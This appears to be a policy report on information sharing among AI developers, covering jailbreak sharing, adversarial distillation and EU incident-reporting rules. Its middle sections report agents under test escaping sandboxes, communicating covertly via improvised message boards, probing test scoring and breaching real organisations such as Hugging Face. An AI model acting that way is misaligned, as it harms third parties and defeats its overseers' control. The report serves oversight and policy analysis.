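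The Forum says the shared information has supported members' efforts to make their models safer, and the May brief adds that it led to "concrete safety and security improvements". The claim is plausible, since some jailbreaks work on more than one company's models. But the Forum doesn't give an example of an improvement or name a company that made one. The Forum is also reporting on its own work, and its members fund it. In a footnote to the testimony, Meserole notes that the Forum is registered as a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations and business leagues, and has a policy against lobbying.

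The Forum does not report how many jailbreaks its members have exchanged, how much each of the six companies has contributed, or how quickly recipients got the information. Delays could have lasted several months, by which time some of the affected models were no longer in use. The agreement is also unpublished, so outsiders can't check the volume or speed of sharing, or how the agreement is enforced.

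It makes sense to keep the content secret, because a public list of shared jailbreaks would show attackers which techniques the companies know about. Totals would reveal very little, so the Forum could publish the number of items in each category, how many members contributed, the typical delay between discovery and sharing, and the proportion of items that led a recipient to change something. The last figure would be the most useful. Meserole argues that sharing channels should concentrate on meaningful information rather than volume, and this figure would show how often recipients acted on what they received.

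### Adversarial distillation as a test case

The members' best-documented cooperation concerns distillation, which means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A developer that wants a better coding model might send a teacher 100,000 programming tasks, store the answers, and train its student on the task-answer pairs until the student produces similar answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. It is called adversarial distillation when someone uses large volumes of another company's outputs in violation of that company's terms.

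The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains why distillers particularly want a model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before its final answer. These steps show the distiller's model how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. Developers usually hide the full chain of thought, so distillers try to get it indirectly. They may ask the developer's model to write out its reasoning on a hard problem, to criticise and improve reasoning they supply, or to explain in detail how it would grade an answer. Students, teachers and software testers make the same requests for innocent reasons, which the Forum concedes makes distillation hard to detect.

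On the day the Forum published that brief, February 23, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after | Evidence linking it to the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, graded answers, replacements for politically sensitive answers | Request data that led to specific researchers |
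| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool and computer use, vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents | Request data, infrastructure and the timing of its product plans |

The three campaigns together generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for roughly four fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1%. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. These figures come from Anthropic, which did not publish the account records behind them. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attribution of each campaign, and the evidence it lists is more specific than the evidence in many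 public threat reports.

The accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks, so a single account reveals little. Anthropic recognised the campaigns by their volume, repetitive prompts and concentration on a few abilities, and by the payment methods and timing that many accounts shared. The distillers bought access from proxy services that resell several companies' models. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

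Pooling information helps when a distiller uses several developers' models. Suppose one sends 2.4 million similar requests, split evenly among three developers, and each developer investigates a group of linked accounts only after they send more than a million requests. Each sees 800,000 and doesn't investigate. If the three compare payment details and prompt patterns, they can recognise a single operation of 2.4 million requests. Anthropic reports that, in some of its cases, industry partners had seen the same actors behaving the same way on their own platforms. It was already sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities in February.

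#### From the April reports to the June hearing

In early April 2026, news spread that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were pooling information on distillation through the Forum. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, describes this as an announcement by the three companies. But City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* attributes the news to a Bloomberg report, and Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* (2026) to unnamed sources familiar with the matter. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists no statement from that month. The news is believable, given what Anthropic had written in February, but the reports contain little detail about how much the companies were exchanging.

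Meserole gave a more cautious account two months later. In written testimony, which the House committee published in one file with Joyce's, Meserole warned that adversarial distillation makes every other cyber threat worse. Meserole also asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under competition and export-control law, adding in a footnote that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. Meserole gave details that are not in the written testimony when answering a question from Representative Vince Fong, as transcribed by Hendrix (2026) in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. The Forum, Meserole said, had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter it at all.

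Meserole runs the Forum and was speaking under oath, so his testimony is better evidence than the April news reports. The two accounts are compatible if the companies were only telling one another about signs of distillation, such as the addresses, payment cards or patterns of prompts they had seen. Countering distillation together might mean agreeing to refuse the same resellers, demand the same proof of identity, or hide the same parts of a model's reasoning. Rivals take a greater legal risk when they make such decisions jointly, because they are deciding whom to serve and on what terms.

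Each company can still act alone. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which distillers had exploited most. It is also developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training without making them worse for customers. But a distiller that faces stricter checks at one company can switch to another, and the companies cannot close the gaps between their defences without discussing them.

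#### A safety problem, a commercial problem or both

The safety argument is that a student model can learn a teacher model's abilities without its safeguards. A distiller who wants a good coding model sends the teacher ordinary coding tasks, few of which it would refuse, so the student gets few examples of refusal. The Forum warns in its brief on distillation that distilled models can keep strong coding abilities while learning little or nothing of the teacher's safety training. If their developer releases them for anyone to download, attackers can use them without any company monitoring them. Meserole adds in written testimony that foreign governments could use the abilities they gain against American infrastructure.

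The commercial argument is that developers spend enormous sums on their models and expect customers to pay for them, while a competitor who copies part of the result can charge much less. City AM presents the April cooperation almost entirely as an attempt to defend the companies' commercial edge and pricing power. FDD mentions both the business risk and the theft of intellectual property.

The two kinds of harm can occur separately. The teacher model's developer has a commercial complaint mainly if it didn't permit the distillation, but even a permitted distillation can produce a dangerous model, because the danger depends largely on the distilled model's abilities and safeguards.

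| | Student has good safeguards | Student has weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's developer allowed it | Neither problem | Safety problem |
| Against the developer's terms | Commercial problem | Both problems |

The Forum's distinction between authorised and adversarial distillation mainly follows the rows of this table. A company that distils an openly licensed model with the owner's permission but leaves out the safeguards creates much the same danger as one that uses fraudulent accounts. An American startup that breaks Anthropic's terms but adds excellent safeguards creates little more than a commercial dispute.

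It is unclear how serious the safety problem is. Neither Anthropic nor the Forum reports an experiment measuring how much more dangerous a model becomes when it is trained on stolen outputs. Anthropic lists coding, reasoning, tool use and similar skills as targets. None of these is specific to weapons, although strong coding also helps an attacker. Meserole told the committee that American models' lead over foreign ones had shrunk from 12–18 months to about 4–6 months while an extensive market for distillation had grown up, and considered the two developments connected. They probably are to some extent, but foreign developers also had more time, experience and published research to draw on, so the shrinking lead doesn't show how much distillation contributed.

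On balance, distillation is both a safety concern and a commercial one, though the evidence for the commercial concern is much firmer. Sharing indicators can be justified on safety grounds alone, because the networks of fraudulent accounts that distillers use can also support other kinds of misuse. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher who testified to the Senate in April, recommends that efforts against distillation concentrate on steps that also help against other threats, such as sharing threat intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse. Toner also warns companies not to use intellectual property concerns as an excuse to withhold information that could help governments and the public understand the risks.

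Distillation is an unusually easy test of whether rivals will share information, because a model that copies B's abilities also competes with A. In the earlier example, sharing a case cost a company 2 units and brought it nothing in return. Suppose instead that A shares its signs of distillation with five other companies, all five block the distiller, and each block saves A half a unit of lost business. A gains 2.5 units from sharing, which leaves it half a unit better off than if it had stayed silent. The three companies' cooperation in April therefore doesn't show that they would be as quick to share a finding that protects only the public. Legal caution held back even this cooperation, although the companies had strong reasons of their own to want it.

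### Who is missing

The Forum last announced new members, Amazon and Meta, in May 2024, and its list of publications up to early September 2026 mentions no others. The most obvious American developer missing from the Forum is SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), formerly xAI and then SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. More than 130 companies took part in the early phase of its programme for businesses that build on Grok, according to *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (2026). Someone banned by all six members can still try Grok, and SpaceXSI won't learn of the bans through the Forum. It may learn of them in other ways, since companies also warn one another directly and publish some indicators.

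Smaller developers are also outside the agreement. They tend to have fewer security staff and see fewer attacks, so they would probably get more useful information from members than they could give. This makes them unattractive partners in a reciprocal exchange, even though attackers may well prefer their models for the same reasons.

Developers outside the United States aren't members either. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation, and telling them how it recognises distillers would help them avoid detection. Members don't have that reason to withhold a jailbreak that helps people make biological weapons. Many people use Chinese models, including the influence operators in OpenAI's reports, and a warning could lead a Chinese developer to strengthen the safeguards in its next release, but the Forum has no channel for sending one. Meserole's request for guidance on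 American export-control law suggests that the law may be another obstacle. Sharing with European developers such as Mistral would raise fewer of these difficulties.

In February the Forum announced that it intended to try voluntary sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still "working to expand" the arrangement. In its publications up to early September, the Forum doesn't report starting a trial or name a company that might take part.

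Wider sharing is difficult partly because each new recipient is another place from which information can leak. If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking a given jailbreak, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 10% with five recipients and about 26% with 15. Wide sharing makes sense for a network address that an attacker will soon abandon, because a leak matters little. But a company might reasonably refuse to send 15 others a technique that reliably gets models to help with a biological weapon, or might send them only a filter that blocks it. The Forum plans to share tools with organisations outside the present group, and a tool of this kind could protect a small developer's model without revealing the attack. The Forum's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks could also help companies decide which items to send more widely.

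Otherwise, the changes since June 2026 have mostly happened outside the Forum. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was working on safety issues with its two main competitors. Later that month, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) cited a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the three companies wanted to launch their own standards body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Their model is FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. According to follow-up reports that Stan cites, the new body's rules would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the approval of external auditors. The companies originally wanted federal oversight of the body, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support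 within the administration.

Unnamed people familiar with the plan described it, and the body's enforcement powers were still undecided. If it follows FINRA closely, it will be able to punish its members, which the Forum is not known to do. It could then require companies to disclose incidents they would rather keep quiet. But the Forum's warning about reporting duties applies here too, because companies may tell one another less if the enforcer can find out what they share. The three companies would therefore have to decide how much the new body may learn from exchanges within the Forum, which also includes Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

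## How incident information moved between companies, victims and evaluators in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a long task on its own, using software tools. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until a week after the break-in ended, when it compared findings with Hugging Face. Both companies and the outside researchers OpenAI invited in have published dated accounts, so the movement of information is unusually easy to follow.

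### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to July 13. The company's staff detected them with a monitoring system that uses AI to sort security alerts, and shut them out. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on July 16, reported that autonomous agents had carried out the attack and that the company didn't know which model powered them. The company had told law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access keys. The post listed none of the indicators that staff had extracted from a log of more than 17,000 events.

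Hugging Face had first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, so the staff ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on the company's own machines. A victim without a suitable model and the machines to run it would have taken longer to work out what had happened and had less information to share.

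Accounts differ on when OpenAI and Hugging Face first communicated. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the date as July 17 and says the company wrote as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the contact to July 16, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* relays a Reuters report in which four people, including Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf, said the companies didn't communicate until July 20. Wolf may not have known about a customer's routine query, or may not have counted it.

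On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, a test of how well models can find and exploit software weaknesses, but did not yet connect it to Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials (passwords and access keys) among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. From these matches, both companies could see that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21.

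Once people at both companies compared specific indicators, they made the connection in less than a day. OpenAI could not have made it from Hugging Face's public post, which contained nothing to compare. If the post had named the server, someone at OpenAI might have recognised it four days earlier. But it isn't clear whether Hugging Face had found the name by then, and a victim has good reason not to publish indicators while the attacker may still be reading. A private message to the server's owner would have avoided that problem.

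OpenAI had seen related behaviour much earlier. On May 26 one of its teams noticed an agent using an improvised message board and gaining internet access that the rules didn't allow. On June 27 an alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were again using a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On July 5 staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of a software service in the test environment. They took it offline, and cyber evaluations resumed on July 7, four days before the break-in. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

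OpenAI reported the software flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the software, on July 6, one day after finding the compromise. Security teams have an established routine for telling vendors about flaws, but they had no comparable routine for reporting that agents under test were cooperating and getting onto the internet. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of the message board at the time. Its account of those weeks mentions no warning to other AI developers.

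Details emerged gradually after July 21. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that AI executives were publicly demanding more information, and that neither company had yet given the exact date of the attack. On July 28 OpenAI (2026) added to its announcement that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, whose owners it was notifying directly. It didn't name them. A day later Fortune (2026) confirmed a Reuters report that the agents had also reached a customer's code on Modal Labs, a cloud platform. Modal's chief technology officer said the company's own systems were not at fault. OpenAI named Modal in its technical report on August 26, but still referred to another affected service only as "Organization 1".

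### Whether one disclosure led to the next

Anthropic began searching its own records in response to OpenAI's announcement, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) gives the same order of events. Anthropic's staff began the review on July 23 and within hours found signs that Claude had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. They stopped all cyber evaluations that day. By July 24 they had identified three incidents, among 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

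On July 27 Anthropic notified the three organisations and Irregular, which had built the tests, and on July 30 it published its findings. By then it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The earliest incidents dated from April. OpenAI's announcement therefore helped organisations with no connection to OpenAI or Hugging Face learn, within about a week, that another developer's model had been in their systems.

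In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic disclosed on September 9. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial pass had flagged, and found no other case of similar severity. Anthropic's count of four excludes an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

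Anthropic had encouraged other developers to review their logs too, and two more companies then confirmed incidents. CNN reported Meta's in August, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and the Indian Express reported Google's in September, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. Anthropic's search is documented as a response to an earlier disclosure, and given the timing, it is a reasonable guess that Meta's and Google's were too. But timing alone is weak evidence, and both companies could have found their incidents through routine monitoring, or heard about them from a victim or a testing partner.

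News of another OpenAI incident moved much more slowly. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. In November, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

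The table gives the dates in 2026, with the delay since the previous step in parentheses. A dash marks a step without an established date.

| Incident | When it happened | Developer found out | Developer told the victim | Developer disclosed or confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 (7 days) | July 20 (same day) | July 21 (1 day) |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April onwards | July 24 (up to 3–4 months) | From July 27 (3 days) | July 30 (3 days) |
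| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August (6–8 months) | By September 9 | September 9 |
| Meta | – | – | – | August |
| Google | – | – | – | September |
| OpenAI agent at the Medicare portal | June | – | September (2–4 months after the breach) | – |

Medicare's two to four months can't fairly be compared with Anthropic's three days, because Medicare's delay is counted from the breach and Anthropic's from discovery. If OpenAI discovered the breach only in September, while going through old logs, its monitoring failed, and a promise to notify victims promptly would have made no difference. If it already knew in late July, when it was reviewing its models' wider activity, it left a government uninformed for at least a month. Fortune reported in October, in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, that the company had by then published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of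 them from May or June. That backlog makes late discovery more believable, but doesn't establish when OpenAI learned of the breach.

Where the dates are known, the longest delay came before the developer knew that anything had happened. Better monitoring can shorten that delay directly, while a sharing agreement can help only indirectly, for example when a warning from another company prompts a search, as it did at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new filter that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning behaviour. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

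### Outside evaluators as a channel

An outside evaluator can examine material that a company would never give a competitor, and publish conclusions that competitors can use. On July 29 OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, study what its agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The investigators analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files, using AI for much of the reading, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

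Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's July announcement had described the agents as going after the solutions to their test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. Another developer that relied on the July account might have protected its answer keys and left its scoring system exposed.

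OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, which left out the first warning signs in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The scope also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation worked. The investigators could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the broad scope and terms of the engagement. The investigators state that, apart from cuts they note in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

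Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. Any investigation that depends on a developer's invitation has this weakness. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigations of the worst incidents and to be able to run the models involved. The Decoder also reported that METR had documented 44 cases of agents misbehaving.

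Anthropic's later agreement with METR is broader. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, runs for eight weeks but can be extended, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. By the time Anthropic announced the agreement, it had also corrected its first account of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe that the real systems it attacked were part of a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and had explained away evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic blames its earlier mistake partly on wanting to disclose quickly.

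Anthropic's first explanation of its models' behaviour needed correcting within weeks, and OpenAI's did not match what outside investigators found. The Record also noted that OpenAI and Hugging Face had initially described different routes into Hugging Face's systems. These cases support the argument in the Forum's May brief that reporting deadlines shouldn't assume the analysis of causes is complete. Companies still have reason to report early, because an announcement that was wrong or incomplete in several respects was enough to start Anthropic's search. A first notice can cover only what happened, when, and which systems were involved, and leave the explanation for later.

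In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, including examples withheld from the public version. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment (pursuing aims or taking actions that their developer does not want) was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. However, the withheld examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could report this publicly without revealing the examples, but engineers at another company would still need to see them, or a careful description of them, to check their own monitoring for the same gaps.

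Evaluators also depend on what a company's employees feel free to tell them. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

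The two accounts could both be partly true, because an employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still break a rule about which documents to send or whom to ask first. Judging whether that happened would require seeing the policies and the messages. Either way, OpenAI employees who are unsure what they may tell METR will probably be more careful now, and investigations like the one in August rely on candid answers. Anthropic's agreement reduces this uncertainty by giving its staff permission in advance.

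### Public disclosure in place of private sharing

OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, yet Anthropic says it began its search because of OpenAI's public announcement. The Forum's exchanges are confidential, so members may still have shared information there. Even a perfect private channel would have made little difference in this case, because OpenAI recognised its agents' role on July 20 and announced it publicly the next day. The announcement also reached Hugging Face's users, smaller developers and governments, which a notice to the Forum's other five members would have missed.

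A private exchange could have helped much more in May, June and early July. OpenAI had no completed break-in to announce then, only agents that had communicated when they shouldn't have and found ways onto the internet. Such near misses could fall under the Forum's agreement as signs of a capability of concern. Anthropic could have started its search 17 days sooner if OpenAI had warned the other members on July 6, when it wrote to JFrog, and 58 days sooner if OpenAI had warned them on May 26. Public disclosure is a poor substitute at this stage, when other developers have the most time to act, because companies rarely publish near misses.

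Public announcements also tend to leave out the details that defenders need first. On July 21 OpenAI described the flawed software in its test environment only in general terms, and it named the product, JFrog's Artifactory, a week later. Withholding the name from the public made sense while attackers could have exploited the flaw in other companies' systems, but OpenAI could have privately told other developers that used Artifactory on the first day, so that they could check it at once. Anthropic used both channels in one of its July cases, publishing an account of the incident and sending the relevant indicators directly to the team that runs PyPI, the public software registry involved.

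Publishing also carries legal risk. In November California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI could hardly have kept its part secret for long, because Hugging Face had already gone public and its evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. By contrast, the two victims Anthropic first reached had noticed nothing. A company that finds a similar incident in its logs next year may be the only party that knows about it, and it will have seen disclosure lead to a lawsuit against OpenAI.

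## What developers must report to the EU AI Office

A company that offers its most capable AI models in the European Union must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. In July 2025, the EU and China were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for this kind of AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

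Article 55(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" what they know about serious incidents and possible remedies (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). They must report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act presumes that a model is a systemic-risk model if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations).

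The article doesn't define "undue delay" in days. The deadlines are in the Code of Practice (the Code), which the Commission published in July 2025 and which companies can follow to show that they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists five of the Frontier Model Forum's six members as signatories. Meta has not signed. SpaceXSI, which is outside the Forum, signed the Code's chapter on safety and security under its old name, xAI. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, as noted by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. Meta must therefore submit the same reports as the others but hasn't committed to the Code's deadlines.

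### What counts as a serious incident

DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition in Article 3(49) of the Act. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
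- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper notes that many of these terms are vague or undefined in the Act, and that companies have complained about this. For example, the dating-app studio that used Claude ran fake profiles that talked with at least 25,000 real people. If each person lost €40, the total would be at least €1 million, but it is unclear from the definition whether small losses should be added up, or whether lost money counts as harm to property at all.

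In September 2025, the European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on Article 73 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some software for screening job applicants, to report serious incidents. The draft expressly excludes the separate reporting duty for systemic-risk models. Developers of these models can still use its interpretation of the shared definition of a serious incident, but the AI Office may interpret that definition differently for models.

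### The Code's deadlines

Commitment 9 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers systemic-risk models, sets a reporting deadline for each type of harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
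| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Developers have longer to report a death than the theft of a model, so the deadlines can't be based on severity alone. They probably reflect how fast the damage can spread before the authorities know about it. The Code allows later reports only in "exceptional circumstances", which it doesn't define.

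The reporting deadline runs from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer doesn't have to be certain, because it must also report if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that the model caused the harm. But a developer can't become aware of an incident if it never looks for one, and even one that looks may find it late. Anthropic discovered a January 2026 incident in August, about seven months later, and any deadline would have run from the discovery.

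The Code tries to limit this problem by requiring signatories to look for incidents in outside sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. Signatories also have to tell users and companies that build on their models how to report an incident to the signatory or directly to the authorities. One practical reason to keep records beforehand, according to the chapter's introduction, is that evidence may be scattered or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident.

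The second row of the table doesn't fit the Act neatly. None of the four harms in Article 3(49) is a cybersecurity breach, and under the chapter's glossary the Act's definition takes priority. A lawyer could therefore argue that stolen weights aren't a serious incident until someone uses them to cause harm. That argument is weak for a signatory, because it would leave the five-day deadline with little to apply to, and readers are supposed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose. Weights are also expensive to produce and arguably property, so their theft could itself count as one of the four harms. The argument would be stronger for a company that hasn't signed the Code.

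### A theft discovered on a Monday

Suppose a signatory discovers on Monday, February 1, 2027, that someone has copied the weights of its best model, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Whoever has the weights can run the model on their own machines and train it to ignore its safeguards.

The first report must reach the AI Office by Saturday, February 6. The Code uses "business days" for some other deadlines but "days" here, so the company should assume the weekend counts. If a national authority is also responsible, it must receive the report by the same date. The first report has seven items.

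| Item | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Copying began around January 18 and ended on January 30 |
| Harm and victims | No known victims outside the company so far |
| Chain of events | The thief used a contractor's login to reach a storage server |
| Model | Name and version |
| Available evidence | Server logs and access records |
| The company's response | Blocked the login, replaced all access keys, hired investigators |
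| Recommended action by the authorities | Warn other developers that use the same storage software |

If the company doesn't yet know something, it says so in the report and files on time. It can leave out the analysis of causes for now, as the Forum wanted reporting rules to allow.

Developers must later add any related pattern they noticed in their monitoring, such as earlier near misses, and an analysis of the root cause, including the model outputs that led to the incident and the inputs that produced them. The root-cause analysis suits cases where an agent broke out of a test much better than it suits theft of model weights. If a person stole the weights with a contractor's password, the model may have produced nothing relevant.

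Suppose the company files on the last possible day and resolves the incident on April 20.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| Saturday, February 6 | First report |
| Saturday, March 6 | First update, four weeks after the first report |
| Saturday, April 3 | Second update |
| Saturday, June 19 | Final report, 60 days after the company resolved the incident |
| At least until June 2032 | The company keeps its records for five years from the date of each document or of the incident, whichever is later |

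The company will probably never get the weights back, but it can still resolve the incident in the Code's sense. To do so, it has to repair the harm "if possible", and assess and reduce the systemic risks connected with the theft. The company and the AI Office have to judge how much the company must do about a copy it no longer controls.

If the company learns on Friday, February 12, that the thieves have used the model to irreversibly damage a power grid, the two-day deadline applies and a report is due on Sunday. The Code lets a company combine similar incidents in one report, but the theft and the damage to the grid are quite different, so the company should report them separately.

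Commitment 9 doesn't require the company to tell other developers anything, although the thieves may try the same login trick on them next. The company can tell them voluntarily through the Forum, or use the seventh item to ask the AI Office to warn them.

### The reporting template

On November 4, 2025, the Commission published a form for serious incident reports. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025) says the form's fields follow the list in Commitment 9. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) says the Commission wanted the form to make reporting consistent and transparent. Act legal noticed that the form has no field for whether a report is the first, an update or the final one, even though the system relies on successive reports. A company can write this at the top of the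 form.

The Commission also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this with the notices companies file after personal data leaks, which don't automatically lead to penalties. It leaves open whether the principle will hold in practice.

The assurance is also limited. Filing a report doesn't concede a breach of the law, but the AI Office may still investigate the facts in it, and American courts aren't bound by the assurance. A company's lawyers will have noticed California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and may go over every sentence of a first report, which could make the five-day deadline hard to meet.

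### How another developer's warning enters monitoring

Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, signatories monitor their models for as long as they offer them. The measure lists 11 example methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find flaws, analysis of logs, and watching public forums and known malware. Competitors' warnings aren't on the list, but the methods are only examples, and a signatory can receive a warning through a reporting channel or find one in a public threat report.

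A warning can create duties for the company that receives it. Suppose developer A sends developer B a jailbreak that gets models to write working attack code. B tries it on its own model and it works, so B's safeguards are weaker than it thought. Before releasing the model, B had to give the AI Office a Model Report, which explains why the model's risks are acceptable. If the jailbreak seriously undermines that explanation, B has to update the report.

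B also searches its logs and finds that a customer used the jailbreak in a serious cyberattack on a hospital. B now has five days to report the attack, or two if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital's work and the hospital counts as critical infrastructure. B might not have discovered the attack without A's warning. But a weak match shouldn't trigger this duty to report. In the earlier example of a shared indicator, fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts were malicious, which is far below a reasonable likelihood that the model caused harm.

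The Code also lists serious incidents and near misses involving a "similar model", which may be another company's, as possible reasons to update a Model Report. Developers use both public and private information to decide which models are similar, and the private information presumably includes what competitors tell them in confidence. If A tells the other Forum members about a near miss, B may have to reconsider its own Model Report, and any update must explain how and why the report changed. B could describe the weakness in its own model without naming A, but what A says in the Forum may still affect members' dealings with the regulator.

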